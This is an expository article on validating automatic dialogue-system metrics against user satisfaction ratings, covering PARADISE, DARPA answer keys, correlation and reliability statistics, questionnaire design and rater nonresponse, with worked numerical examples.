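# Checking automatic metrics for conversational AI against user satisfaction ratings

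## Why an automatic metric has to be checked against users

A conversational system is a computer program that people use by talking or typing to it over several turns. To judge whether each new version is better than the last, its developers rely mostly on automatic metrics, which software computes from the logs without asking the user anything, such as how many conversations reached their goal, how many turns they took, and how many words the speech recogniser got wrong. User satisfaction, which users report in a survey, a star rating or a thumbs up or down, is harder to collect, so developers hope that the metrics track it. An early and influential method for testing whether they do comes from *PARADISE* (1997), by Walker, Litman and colleagues at AT&T Labs. The paper starts from two Italian train-timetable systems that nobody could rank.

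Both systems answered telephone enquiries, and both had a poor speech recogniser. Suppose a caller says she wants to go from Torino to Milano and the recogniser returns Trento instead of Torino. One system asks a yes-or-no question, "Do you want to go from Trento to Milano?", and confirms every later item in the same way. The other includes its guess in its next question, "What time do you want to leave from Trento?", and relies on her to object.

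In *Metrics for evaluating dialogue strategies in a spoken language system*, Danieli and Gerbino (1995) compared two spoken language systems at CSELT, a telecommunications laboratory in Turin. Twenty people who had never used a computerised telephone service made the first set of calls in March 1993, and fifteen laboratory staff made the second set in May. Everyone called both systems.

| | Confirming system | Quick system |
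|---|---|---|
| Newcomers: calls that succeeded | 77.6% | 51.0% |
| Newcomers: average turns | 20 | 11 |
| Newcomers: average time | 5 min 15 s | 3 min 20 s |
| Staff: calls that succeeded | 96.6% | 83.3% |
| Staff: average turns | 21 | 11 |
| Staff: average time | 5 min 9 s | 2 min 59 s |

The quick system needed about half as many turns, and the confirming system succeeded more often. As Walker and colleagues pointed out, Danieli and Gerbino had no way of telling which of these mattered more. As a rough calculation, suppose that callers whose calls fail ring again until one succeeds. Average call time divided by success rate then gives the time spent per successful enquiry. For newcomers the two systems are nearly equal, at about 6 minutes 46 seconds with the confirming system and 6 minutes 32 seconds with the quick one. For staff the quick system is much faster, at 3 minutes 35 seconds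 against 5 minutes 20. But some callers will not ring again, and some may hang up believing a wrong departure time. For them a failure is much worse than losing three minutes, and the confirming system is probably better. The logs contain success rates and durations, but not how much a failed call matters to the caller.

The two systems also differed in more ways than later accounts suggest. Callers could ask the confirming system about sleeping cars, restaurants and fares, but only for one route per call. The quick system handled several routes per call but no questions about services. Danieli and Gerbino attributed the confirming system's longer calls partly to those extra questions and partly to its not ending the call when recognition went badly. They gave callers a questionnaire, but the comments on it went into a separate technical report, so the published comparison does not relate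 callers' opinions to the length or success of their own calls. They ended by calling for ways to evaluate effectiveness and friendliness from the user's point of view.

### The systems, and the appeal of scoring them without users

The train systems belong to the oldest family of conversational systems in practical use, telephone services that fill slots. Such a service asks the caller for details, such as departure city, arrival city and time of day, until it has enough to query a database. The AT&T group later applied PARADISE to three of its own slot-filling services. According to the *Survey on Evaluation Methods for Dialogue Systems* (2019), these were ELVIS for reading email, ANNIE for voice dialling and messaging, and TOOT for train schedules. Voice assistants on phones and smart speakers handle similar requests across many tasks. Chatbots converse in text, often with no form to fill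 and no fixed goal. The newest kind is the agent built on a language model, which can use other software during a conversation. In customer support, for instance, an agent may check a customer's identity, look up the refund policy and issue the refund.

Developers want to score conversational systems without needing users. Boisen and Bates (1992), in *A Practical Methodology for the Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems*, wanted automatic scoring so that they could test on large quantities of data with less human effort. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) makes much the same case for checks written in code, which are fast, cheap and reproducible. A team can run them on every change to the software, before a bad version reaches customers. Human graders are slow and expensive, and a live comparison between two versions takes days or weeks to give a clear answer. Few users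 volunteer feedback, and those who do tend to report severe problems. But Anthropic also warns that automated tests can create false confidence if they do not match how people really use the system.

Using several metrics does not remove the train problem, because someone still has to combine them. Anthropic gives the example of a support agent scored on whether it resolved the ticket, finished in under ten turns and used an appropriate tone. A team can require a pass on all three or add them up with weights. Either way, the team has decided how many extra turns a resolved ticket is worth, and that decision is a guess unless the team has consulted users.

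### Scoring against reference answers

Before PARADISE, the main way to avoid such guesses was to score only whether the system's answers were right. The US defence research agency DARPA funded several groups to build systems that answered spoken questions about air travel from a shared flight database. The groups had no agreed way to represent what a sentence means, so from 1990 they compared the systems' answers instead. They recorded people asking a prototype questions, and annotators wrote the correct database answer to each one. Every system received the same recorded questions, and a program compared its answers with the correct ones.

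Deciding which answers to count as correct took a good deal of work. A traveller who asks when the earliest flight leaves could reasonably be given the time alone, or the time with the airline and flight number, so the scorers began with a minimal answer and did not penalise extra fields. This rewarded padding because, as Boisen and Bates showed, one full row of data for American Airlines flight 152 would count as correct whether the traveller had asked when that flight leaves, which flight to Chicago is the earliest, or whether the 9:20 serves a meal. The scorers therefore added a maximal answer, and a correct response had to contain everything in the minimal answer and nothing beyond the maximal one. They also had to rule on questions of meaning, such as whether a snack counts as a meal or whether a flight with a stop in Chicago is direct. By 1992 the list of such rulings had about 60 entries.

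They had to set a weight too, because a wrong answer seemed worse than an admission that the system had no answer. They counted it twice as heavily:

weighted error = number of unanswered questions + 2 × number of wrong answers

The weight of 2 on wrong answers, against 1 on unanswered questions, was chosen by judgement. *Multi-Site Data Collection and Evaluation in Spoken Language Understanding* (Hirschman, Bates and colleagues, 1993) reports an experiment in which users of one system noticed 90 percent of its errors before asking their next question, and lost several turns only on the rest. The experimenters estimated that the right weight for that system was 1.25. The difference is large enough to reverse a ranking. For example, if two hypothetical systems are each asked 100 questions, one might give 20 wrong answers and leave none unanswered, while the other gives no wrong answers and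 leaves 30 unanswered. With a weight of 2, their error scores are 40 and 30. With a weight of 1.25, they are 25 and 30, so the first system ranks higher.

A more basic problem was that the answer key fitted only one way of conducting a conversation. Later questions in a dialogue depend on earlier ones ("the cheapest one" means nothing unless some flights are on the screen), so a system that got an earlier question wrong would fail on everything after it. In *Beyond Class A*, Hirschman, Dahl and colleagues (1990) proposed resetting the system after each question by giving it the original question and the original display, which would put it back on the recorded path for the next one. This made whole dialogues testable, but the systems would always be following a recorded conversation instead of conducting their own.

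The comparison program accepted only database answers as correct, so it marked any question from the system as an error. It would have counted every question the confirming train system asked as a wrong answer. If a traveller's words made sense only as a reply to a question from the recording system, the annotators classed them as unscorable. For this and other reasons, about a third of the 1,002 utterances in the November 1992 test were unscorable. The recordings also included the effects of the recording system's mistakes, such as travellers repeating themselves to correct errors that the tested system might never have made. The score ignored speed of response. A correct score also did not always mean that the user got a useful answer. Hirschman and colleagues gave the example of a system that mistakes "Tuesday" for "Wednesday". If every flight runs daily, the answer matches the key, but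 a user who sees Wednesday's flights has good reason to reject it.

Walker, Litman and colleagues concluded in *Evaluating Interactive Dialogue Systems* (1997) that a single answer key cannot fairly score systems that respond to the same request in different ways, such as giving a summary, asking a question to narrow things down, or reading out a list. The problem has persisted beyond telephone systems. Anthropic describes a flight-booking test that recorded a failure when its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy and so reached a better solution for the user than the key allowed.

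### A proxy and its criterion

Developers need to check an automatic metric against a measure from outside the logs, called the criterion. The metric is a proxy, a measure that stands in for one that is harder to obtain. To validate it, developers choose a criterion, measure both on the same conversations, and see how well the proxy predicts the criterion.

Unless a metric is checked against users, we can't be sure even whether a high value is good or bad. Hirschman and colleagues gave the example of the number of utterances a person needs to complete a task. A high count could mean that the person was frustrated and kept repeating a question, or that the person was intrigued by the system and wanted to see what it could do. They wanted benchmark scores that would correlate well with user satisfaction, and in October 1992 they ran a trial of five systems, collecting timings, human judgements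 of the logs and a satisfaction questionnaire. They had also meant to compare the judgements of the logs with the reference-answer scores, but could not because at several sites the version that talked to people had diverged from the version used in the test.

PARADISE turned the comparison into a method by fitting a formula to user satisfaction ratings. The formula weights task success and dialogue costs (such as turns, delays and repairs) by how well they predict satisfaction. Once the weights are known, a developer can stop surveying users and predict satisfaction from the logs alone, although Walker and colleagues cautioned against applying the formula to other systems or tasks without further tests.

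User satisfaction is only one possible criterion for checking a metric. Walker and colleagues wanted to maximise usability, and they used satisfaction as its indicator because researchers in the field already collected it. They noted that data on willingness to use or pay for a system might show a different pattern. A railway might care more about how many callers end up ringing a human clerk. A metric that one of these criteria supports may fail against another, so calling a metric "validated" means little without naming the criterion.

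### Measuring the agreement

Most studies use a correlation coefficient, a number between −1 and +1, to report how well a metric and a rating agree. At +1 the two rise together perfectly, at −1 one falls as the other rises, and at 0 there is no relation of the kind the coefficient measures. Three versions are common, and five invented calls show how they differ.

| Call | Turns | Rating (1 to 5) |
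|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 5 |
| B | 8 | 3 |
| C | 10 | 4 |
| D | 12 | 2 |
| E | 24 | 1 |

Pearson's correlation measures how closely the points lie to a straight line. For these calls it is −0.85, meaning that longer calls get lower ratings fairly regularly. Spearman's correlation compares only the rankings, shortest to longest against worst-rated to best-rated, and it is −0.90. Kendall's correlation compares pairs of calls. Five calls make ten pairs, and the longer call has the lower rating in every pair except B and C. One pair in agreement minus nine in disagreement, divided by ten, gives −0.80.

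The choice between Pearson and the rank measures matters when a few conversations are extreme. If call E had run to 60 turns and nothing else had changed, the Pearson correlation would weaken to −0.76 and the two rank correlations would stay the same. Pearson also treats the step from 1 to 2 stars as equal to the step from 4 to 5, which may not be how users see it. Many studies therefore report more than one measure. *TracSum* (2025), which checked automatic scores for medical summaries against human scores, reported a Pearson correlation of 0.577 and a Spearman correlation of 0.612.

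R-squared is the share of the variation in ratings that a fitted formula accounts for. The ratings in the table average 3, and their squared distances from that average add up to 10. The best straight line through the points starts at 5.28 and drops by 0.19 for each turn. The squared distances of the ratings from this line add up to 2.78, which is 7.22 less than the original 10, so R-squared is 0.72. With a single metric and a straight line, R-squared is Pearson's correlation squared, so the correlation of 0.577 in *TracSum* corresponds to only about a third of the variation. With several metrics in one formula, R-squared means the same thing. In the worked example in PARADISE, task success and the number of repairs together account for 92 percent of the variation in satisfaction, but Walker and colleagues made up the data to illustrate the arithmetic, and that figure should not be expected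 from real users.

None of these numbers shows that a metric causes the ratings. Long calls may get poor ratings because callers dislike long calls, or because difficult requests make calls longer and also annoy callers. If difficult requests are the cause, shortening the calls will not improve the ratings.

The correlation between metric and rating also depends on whether a researcher computes it across single conversations or across each system's average scores. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs* (2026) defines both for generated text. The system-level correlation compares the averages, and the sample-level correlation compares the systems' outputs on each test item and then averages the results over items. The two can differ a great deal because averaging hides the scatter among individual users. For a pair of systems like the Italian ones, the system-level correlation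 is uninformative because a straight line always passes through two points, which makes the correlation +1 or −1 whatever the metric, unless the systems tie.

Validation usually follows the same order. Researchers collect ratings from people who have used the system, and measure success, cost and errors in the same conversations. They then fit the formula's weights by regression and test whether it still predicts ratings for systems not used in the fitting, or they replace the formula with a trained model or a language model acting as judge. It makes sense to use the metric to choose between two versions of a system only after these steps. Even a metric that predicts ratings well needs a further check, because satisfied users have sometimes not achieved their goal. That check matters most when developers train a system to raise its predicted satisfaction, and the need for it limits how far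 they can trust any validated metric.

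## Collecting satisfaction ratings to check against

Anyone collecting satisfaction ratings to check a metric has to decide what to ask, whom to ask, when, and how often. Each choice affects the ratings, and therefore which metrics appear to work.

### What to ask

The survey that the AT&T group used with PARADISE has eight questions. Hajdinjak and Mihelič (2006) list them in *The PARADISE Evaluation Framework*, with the aspect of the system each one covers. The table shortens some of the wording.

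| Aspect | Question |
|---|---|
| Speech output | Was the system easy to understand? |
| Speech recognition | Did the system understand what you said? |
| Ease of the task | Was it easy to find the message you wanted? |
| Pace | Was the pace of interaction appropriate? |
| User's expertise | Did you know what you could say at each point? |
| Speed of response | How often was the system sluggish? |
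| Expected behaviour | Did the system work the way you expected? |
| Future use | Would you use the system regularly when away from your desk? |

Most questions offer five answers, such as "almost never" to "almost always", and a few offer only yes, no or maybe. Researchers convert the answers to numbers from 1 to 5 and add them up, so a user's satisfaction score is between 8 and 40. They fit the PARADISE formula to this total.

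Hone and Graham (2000), in *Towards a tool for the Subjective Assessment of Speech System Interfaces (SASSI)*, argued that adding ratings together is meaningful only if there is evidence that all the items measure the same thing. Otherwise, one is adding "chalk to cheese". Suppose one caller uses a fast system that keeps mishearing her. She gives it 5 for pace and speed of response, 1 for recognition and ease of the task, and 3 for everything else. Another caller uses a slow system that hears him perfectly, and his ratings swap the 5s and 1s. Both totals are 24, so a developer who has only the totals can't tell that one system needs a better recogniser and the other needs to be faster.

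They also complained that researchers had chosen the questions in surveys of the time by what seemed right to them. The researchers had not checked whether people would give the same answers on another occasion, or shown that the answers measured acceptance of the system. Some surveys also seemed too insensitive to be useful. In a large 1999 experiment, McInnes and colleagues compared versions of the same interface with perfect, intermediate and low recognition accuracy, and the overall questionnaire scores did not differ. A recognition metric checked against that questionnaire would have looked worthless. Larsen (2003), in *Assessment of spoken dialogue system usability*, likewise concluded that researchers mostly improvised satisfaction measures for speech systems and rarely validated them, even in PARADISE.

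Hone and Graham instead used people's answers to decide which questions belong together. They wrote 50 statements, such as "the system is accurate" and "I felt tense using the system", and asked users to agree or disagree on a seven-point scale. They collected 226 questionnaires on eight speech systems, including telephone dialling, in-car controls, a voice-operated stereo and telephone banking, and kept 214 after removing incomplete and extreme responses. They also removed six statements about the system's voice and messages, because one of the systems gave no spoken feedback. They then ran a factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for groups of items whose answers rise and fall together. Based on the results, they dropped ten more statements that fitted no group or fitted several, including "the interaction with the system is natural". The remaining 34 statements fell into six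 groups and make up the questionnaire, which they called SASSI.

| Group | Statements | Example | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| System response accuracy | 9 | The system makes few errors | 0.90 |
| Likeability | 9 | I enjoyed using the system | 0.91 |
| Cognitive demand | 5 | I felt calm using the system | 0.88 |
| Annoyance | 5 | The interaction is repetitive | 0.77 |
| Habitability | 4 | I always knew what to say | 0.75 |
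| Speed | 2 | The system responds too slowly | 0.69 |

Habitability, one of SASSI's six groups, is how well the user's idea of how the system works matches how it really works. Cronbach's alpha measures how consistently people answer the items within a group, normally on a scale from 0 to 1. Widely used scales generally need 0.80, which three of the six groups reach. A developer using SASSI can add up the scores within each group and keep the groups separate. The two callers above would score their systems very differently on accuracy and speed.

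The six groups are less settled than they look in the table. Some 96 of the 226 questionnaires came from a telephone dialler with a vocabulary of about 20 words, and only the banking service involved much conversation. Hone and Graham said they needed to test the groups on more complex systems and new respondents. Fourteen years later, in *Usability measurement for speech systems*, Hone (2014) wrote that SASSI had completed only the first stage of its development. She wanted answers from at least 300 users, a repeat of the questionnaire after about two months to see whether people gave the same answers, and a comparison with sales and usage figures.

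Hajdinjak and Mihelič kept the PARADISE survey but also tried adding up only some of its answers. They were developing a telephone weather service and wanted to evaluate its dialogue manager, the component that decides what the system does next. In both of their experiments, a hidden person listened to the users in place of the system, so that recognition errors would not dominate the results. In the first experiment, with 76 users, the hidden person also decided how to respond. In the second, with 68, the new dialogue manager did. They fitted one formula to the sum of all eight answers and another to the sum of the four that they thought reflected the dialogue manager: recognition, ease of the task, speed of response and expected behaviour. The table shows how much of the variation in each sum the formulas accounted for, with and without the roughly 10 percent of the data removed as outliers.

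| | All eight questions | Four chosen questions |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 58% | 59% |
| First experiment, outliers kept | 44% | 39% |
| Second experiment | 26% | 46% |
| Second experiment, outliers kept | 18% | 34% |

The shorter sum helped a great deal in the second experiment but hardly at all in the first, where it did worse with the outliers kept. Part of the gain also comes from how Hajdinjak and Mihelič chose the four questions. They chose them for their subject but also because their measures predicted them well, which makes the measures look better. In the first experiment the formula for future use accounted for less than 10 percent of the variation, yet a company may care more about whether people will come back than about any of the other seven answers. It is safer to choose the questions before checking how well the metrics predict them.

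### Whom to ask

Users know what they wanted from a system and whether they got it, but they may be unavailable or unwilling to fill in a form. Many researchers therefore pay outside annotators to read the transcript and estimate how satisfied the user was. In *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution*, Ferreira, Tavares and colleagues (2026) tested how well this works on TWIZ-v2, an assistant that ran on Amazon's Alexa devices and guided people through recipes and do-it-yourself jobs with voice, text, images and video. Over 12 months it was open to every Alexa user in the United States, and it invited users to give a rating from 1 to 5 at the end of a conversation. The researchers left out conversations of fewer than three turns and those in which over a tenth of the turns were unrelated to the assistant's job. That left 30,000 conversations, of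 which just over 5,000 had ratings.

The researchers drew 100 of the rated conversations, 20 at each of the five rating levels, and asked three annotators to read the transcripts and rate them from the user's point of view. The annotators agreed with one another fairly well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.70, but their correlation with the users was only 0.24. When the researchers grouped ratings of 1 and 2 as negative and 3 to 5 as positive, the annotators agreed with one another 80 percent of the time and with the users 61 percent of the time. An annotator who marked every transcript positive would have matched the users 60 percent of the time, because users had rated 60 of the 100 conversations 3 or higher.

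Ferreira and colleagues attribute the gap to stricter annotators, whose average was 2.7 against the users' 3.4. But 3.4 is the average over all the rated conversations. The 100 conversations in the sample included 20 at each level, so their user average was 3.0, and the annotators were about 0.3 stricter. Strictness alone would not lower a rank correlation, so the annotators must have ordered the conversations differently from the users, perhaps because a transcript contains little about what happened in the kitchen. The sample may exaggerate the problem, since it had equal numbers at each level while live ratings bunched at 1 and 5.

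Users who started a task gave an average rating of 3.84, against 3.05 for those who did not, and those who finished gave 4.17. Recipes scored 4.01 and do-it-yourself tasks 3.72. Having a screen on the device made little difference. Of 39 measures computed from the conversations, how far the user got through the task had the strongest Spearman correlation with the rating, at 0.26. Ratings tended to be lower when the opening stage took more turns (−0.16), when users were wordier (−0.14) and, very slightly, when users took longer to answer (−0.06). None of these correlations is strong. Still, a program that only counted completed steps agreed with users about as well as people who read the transcripts did, although the two figures come from different sets of conversations. Pushing people into tasks might not please them, because someone who finds a recipe she likes is more likely both to start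 it and to be happy.

Outside annotators came closer to the users' ratings in Chu, Ai and colleagues (2022), *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search*. In that study, 51 people looked for information they really wanted by chatting with a person who imitated a search system and searched the web for them. The users rated each turn and the whole conversation from 0 to 4, and three outsiders then rated the same conversations. For whole conversations, the outsiders' kappa, which is their agreement corrected for chance, was −0.13, slightly worse than chance. Much of the disagreement was over whether a good conversation deserved a 3 or a 4, and this form of kappa counts that difference as heavily as one between 0 and 4. In more than 85 percent of cases, all three gave the same grade, or two agreed and the third was one grade away.

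With grades 3 and 4 merged, the user agreed with the outsiders in 91 percent of the conversations on which all three outsiders agreed. When two agreed and one dissented, the user agreed with the majority 68 percent of the time, with the dissenter 22 percent, and with neither in the rest. A majority vote therefore discards opinions that the user quite often shares. Chu and colleagues also let the outsiders see one another's grades, which raised kappa to 0.40, and then discuss their differences, which raised it to 0.96. But outsiders who settle on a grade together will agree even if they are wrong about the user.

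Outsiders also struggle to separate satisfaction from other qualities. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) had crowd workers rate 200 film-recommendation conversations on 18 qualities. Ratings of satisfaction, trust, intention to use and intention to buy were very strongly correlated with one another. Ratings of accuracy, usefulness and ease of use were also strongly correlated with one another. Müller and colleagues call this a halo effect, in which a general impression of the conversation influences every answer. A sum of such ratings would pass Hone and Graham's test because they measure one thing, but that thing is the reader's overall impression of a transcript.

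An even cheaper option is to have a language model play the user and then ask it how satisfied it was. *Human vs. Agent in Task-Oriented Conversations* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,856 conversations with simulated users and 2,124 with real people, all about planning trips, meals, gifts or a course of study. Both the simulated and real users rated the assistant from 0 to 2 on three scales, and outside annotators also rated the simulated conversations. The table gives the percentage of conversations that received the top mark.

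| | Level of detail | Practical use | Variety of options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated users, rating themselves | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% |
| Annotators, on the same conversations | 88.9% | 82.8% | 74.0% |
| Real users, on their own conversations | 68.3% | 59.1% | 69.2% |

The first two rows are the fairest comparison because they concern the same conversations. In meal planning, the simulated users gave full marks for variety 59 percent of the time and the annotators 18 percent. The real users talked to a wider range of assistants, which could explain part of their lower scores. The simulated users were also far more agreeable during the conversations, giving positive feedback in 99.6 percent of them, against 25 percent for people, and promising to follow the advice in 96 percent, against 14 percent. For checking a metric, the excess of top marks is worse than a simple bias because it leaves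 little variation to predict. Only about six of the 1,856 conversations got less than full marks for detail. A newer model might rate more harshly, but a developer would need ratings from real people to show that.

### When to ask, and how often

A survey at the end of a conversation gives one overall score. This is the natural score to check measures such as total time or task success against, but it does not show where things went wrong. Ratings of individual turns show this, and they produce far more data from the same number of people. Asking after every reply would interrupt the conversation, so researchers usually collect these ratings after it ends, when the user already knows how it turned out.

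The instructions for turn ratings matter as much as the timing. In *Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning for Efficient User Satisfaction Prediction in Conversational Agents* (2020), annotators saw each turn with a few of its neighbours and were told to judge that turn alone. In *Simulating User Satisfaction for the Evaluation of Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2021), 40 annotators rated satisfaction just before each user message, then scored the whole dialogue. On their five-point scale, a 5 meant the system met the request completely and efficiently, and a 4 meant it met the request but took extra turns. A link between extra turns and lower scores in these ratings would therefore come partly from the instructions, so a scale meant for checking a metric should not mention what the metric counts.

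Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark*, recruited 115 Chinese speakers to plan meals, gifts, trips and courses of study with a language-model assistant, following their own needs and preferences. After each conversation, the participants rated every reply they had received from 1 (not helpful) to 5 (no obvious better response). For a score of 3 or less, they also picked a reason, such as too little detail or an impractical plan. The 8,060 ratings averaged 4.23.

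The researchers then tried to predict the ratings automatically, for 6,474 turns by 90 of the users. Language-model judges given the conversation but no information about the user reached Pearson correlations between 0.13 and 0.21. A much cruder method, copying the score the same user gave a similar turn in another kind of task, reached 0.33. This suggests that a good part of a rating depends on the person giving it, since some people use the whole scale and others give 4 to nearly everything. The best method gave the judge a summary of the user's past ratings and preferences, then adjusted its scores to match the user's rating habits. It reached 0.36, which still explains only 13 percent of the variation in ratings.

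Wang, Guo and colleagues used this last judge to build a benchmark called PersTurnBench. At each of 300 points in the recorded conversations, a new model writes the reply and the judge predicts how the original user would have rated it. Every model replies to the same users at the same points, which is an advantage over collecting new conversations for each model. But no user has read the new replies, and a judge whose ratings correlate at 0.36 with users' ratings could easily miss small differences between models. The researchers describe the benchmark as a way to screen models before a user study.

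The 8,060 turn ratings come from 115 people, so they are not independent, and a correlation across all of them mixes differences between people with differences between replies. Subtracting each person's average from their ratings before computing the correlation shows whether the metric tends to score a reply higher when the same user rated it higher.

Live products usually collect less feedback, either a star rating at the end or a thumbs up or down beside a reply. A thumbs up or down takes a second to give but cannot separate "fine" from "excellent". This loses little information when ratings cluster at the two ends of the scale, as they did for TWIZ-v2. The bigger difficulty with both methods is that most users give no rating.

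### Users who do not answer

In the TWIZ-v2 study, users rated 16.7 percent of conversations, which Ferreira and colleagues considered a good rate and attributed to the explicit request. In PULSE, a study of software agents in live use, the rate was about 5 percent. The ratings of 1 and 5 suggest that people answer mainly after very good or very bad experiences. Collecting more conversations would make the averages more precise, but that would be enough only if the users who gave no rating were like those who did. Without some such assumption, we can infer almost nothing about the unrated 83.3 percent of TWIZ-v2 conversations from the average of 3.44. If they had all been rated 1, the overall average would be 1.41, and if they had all been rated 5, it would be 4.74.

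Neither extreme is likely, but much smaller effects can mislead a developer. Suppose that of 1,000 users, 300 are delighted (5), 500 are indifferent (3) and 200 are angry (1), so the true average is 3.2. If 30 percent of the delighted, 5 percent of the indifferent and 30 percent of the angry leave a rating, the ratings average 3.34, which is close to the true average. If the developer then moves the rating request to a later screen, and half of the angry users who used to answer quit before reaching it, the average rises to 3.83 although nobody's opinion has changed. If an automatic metric happened to improve at the same time, the ratings would appear to confirm it.

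The logs cover both raters and non-raters, so a developer can first check whether the two groups differ in conversation length, errors and task completion. The published TWIZ-v2 figures allow a rough version of this check. Ratings averaged 3.84 among people who started a task, 3.05 among those who did not, and 3.44 overall, so about 49 percent of the raters must have started a task. Among all users, 56 percent selected a task, which is the step before starting it. On this one measure, the raters seem fairly similar to users as a whole. If they had differed, the developer could have weighted the ratings to match the proportions of starters and non-starters among all users.

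Such weighting corrects only for differences recorded in the logs. Two people may have identical conversations, but only the irritated one may leave a rating. To detect this, the developer needs ratings from people who don't normally give them. The developer can send a reminder or offer a small payment to a random sample of non-raters, then compare their ratings with the volunteers'. Another option is to vary the request at random, showing some users a discreet icon and others a prominent question. The two groups have the same experience on average, so if the prominent question produces more ratings and a different mean, the people who answer unprompted are not typical. Neither method covers people who refuse every request or leave before it appears. The TWIZ-v2 analysis excluded conversations of one or two turns, where some of the most disappointed users would be.

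### How noisy ratings limit the correlation

Even a full set of ratings from the right people contains noise. The same user might give a 4 today and a 3 tomorrow for the same conversation. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences rather than noise. If 30 percent of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between conversations, the reliability is 0.30.

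Noise weakens the correlation between a metric and the ratings in a predictable way. A correlation is the amount by which two measures vary together, divided by the product of their standard deviations. Random noise does not change how much they vary together on average, but it makes the standard deviations larger. A measure with a reliability of 0.30 has a standard deviation 1/√0.30, or 1.83, times as large as the signal in it. The observed correlation is therefore smaller than the true one:

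observed r = true r × √(reliability of the metric × reliability of the ratings)

The psychologist Charles Spearman published this relationship in 1904. *The reliability paradox*, a paper on cognitive tests, uses it to explain why two tasks that measure the same ability can appear almost unrelated. Even a noise-free metric that tracks the signal perfectly, with a true r of 1, can have an observed correlation no higher than the square root of the ratings' reliability. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) uses that square root as the ceiling for any model that predicts average human ratings.

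Müller and colleagues' film conversations give realistic numbers. After allowing for the fact that some annotators are stricter than others, they found a reliability of 0.30 for one person's satisfaction rating and 0.69 for the average of about five. The second follows from the first, because averaging k ratings leaves the signal as it is and divides the variation from noise by k:

reliability of the average = k × 0.30 / (1 + (k − 1) × 0.30)

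With their average of 5.14 raters per conversation, this gives 0.69. Suppose a metric's true correlation with satisfaction is 0.60. Its reliability is close to 1 if it is a count of turns, but might be 0.80 if it is a score from a language-model judge that varies from run to run.

| | One rater (0.30) | Five raters (0.69) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest possible correlation | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Turn count, true r of 0.60 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
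| Language-model judge, true r of 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.45 |

The same relationship between a metric and satisfaction would look weaker in a study that uses single ratings than in one that averages several. A developer comparing a turn count tested on single ratings with an equally good judge tested on averages of five would prefer the judge. Researchers can easily average ratings from several annotators, but they can't do this with users, because only one person had the conversation. The reliability of that person's rating is also hard to measure, since this requires asking the same question twice. Surveys that ask several questions about the same thing, such as SASSI, help because errors on single questions partly cancel.

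The ceiling is itself an estimate, and it can be quite uncertain. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) audited language-model judges against workers' ratings in hundreds of occupations. The researchers repeatedly split the workers in each occupation into two halves and found a typical correlation of only 0.049 between the halves' averages. They converted that into a reliability of 0.093 for all the workers together and a ceiling of about 0.30. But the reported interval for the correlation runs from 0.010 to 0.087, which puts the ceiling anywhere from 0.14 to 0.40.

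Dividing an observed correlation by the square root gives an estimate of the true one, but the estimate is erratic when the measures are unreliable. *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks may not localize* simulated psychological tests with a true correlation of 0.80, and the corrected values ranged from 0.38 to an impossible 1.72. It is better to report the raw correlation and the reliability side by side.

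Correcting for noise also doesn't help in choosing which raters to believe. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one language-model judge with two panels that had rated the same 1,600 text summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with three experts and at 0.03 to 0.07 with five crowd workers. Both panels' average ratings were reliable, so carelessness among the crowd workers doesn't explain the gap. The experts predicted the crowd's ratings no better than the judge did. The two panels were consistently measuring different things, much as the TWIZ-v2 annotators agreed with one another but not with the users. Choosing between panels requires deciding whose opinion the metric is meant to represent.

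## Measuring task success, dialogue cost and errors

To check a metric against ratings, a developer also has to measure whether each rated conversation succeeded, how much of the user's time and effort it took, and how many mistakes the system made. PARADISE measures success only by the outcome, so systems with very different dialogue styles can be scored against the same answer key.

### Writing a task as a table

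Walker and colleagues describe a task as a set of attributes and the values each can take. The attributes are the pieces of information that the caller and the system must exchange, and the simplified timetable task has four of them.

| Attribute | Possible values | Who has to learn it |
|---|---|---|
| Departure city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | System |
| Arrival city | Milano, Roma, Torino, Trento | System |
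| Departure range | Morning, evening | System |
| Departure time | 6 am, 8 am, 6 pm, 8 pm | Caller |

Experimenters give each caller a scenario, such as finding an evening train from Torino to Milano. The key for that scenario lists the correct values as Torino, Milano, evening and 8 pm. After the call, an evaluator records the values that the caller and system ended up with for the same four attributes and compares them with the key. If the system mishears Torino as Trento and the caller corrects it, the final values still match the key, so the misunderstanding counts only as a dialogue cost. This method avoids a problem with DARPA's answer keys, under which any question from the system counted as an error.

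To score a system, the evaluator pools its calls in a confusion matrix, a grid with the key's values as columns and the values from the calls as rows. Matches fall on the diagonal and uncorrected misunderstandings fall elsewhere. Walker and colleagues invented 100 calls to each of the two Italian train systems, based loosely on Danieli and Gerbino's results. The diagonals for departure city are as follows.

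| City in the key | Calls | Right with confirming system | Right with quick system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milano | 30 | 22 | 16 |
| Roma | 30 | 29 | 20 |
| Torino | 25 | 16 | 9 |
| Trento | 15 | 11 | 6 |
| Total | 100 | 78 | 51 |

### Kappa for the two train systems

With four attributes and 100 calls, each matrix has 400 entries. The confirming system has 318 of them right and the quick system 236, so the observed agreement is 0.795 and 0.59. But a system that guessed would also get some right, and it would get more right on an easy task than on a hard one. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

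kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

PARADISE estimates chance agreement from the key alone, by squaring each value's share of the entries and adding the squares. For the 14 values and 400 entries here, the sum is 0.079. The two systems had the same scenarios, so this figure applies to both.

- Confirming system: (0.795 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.777
- Quick system: (0.59 − 0.079) / (1 − 0.079) = 0.555

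Kappa also works for a single call, where it gives partial credit. A call with all four values right scores 1, a call with two right scores 0.46, and a call with one right scores 0.19. A plain success rate would count the last two as failures.

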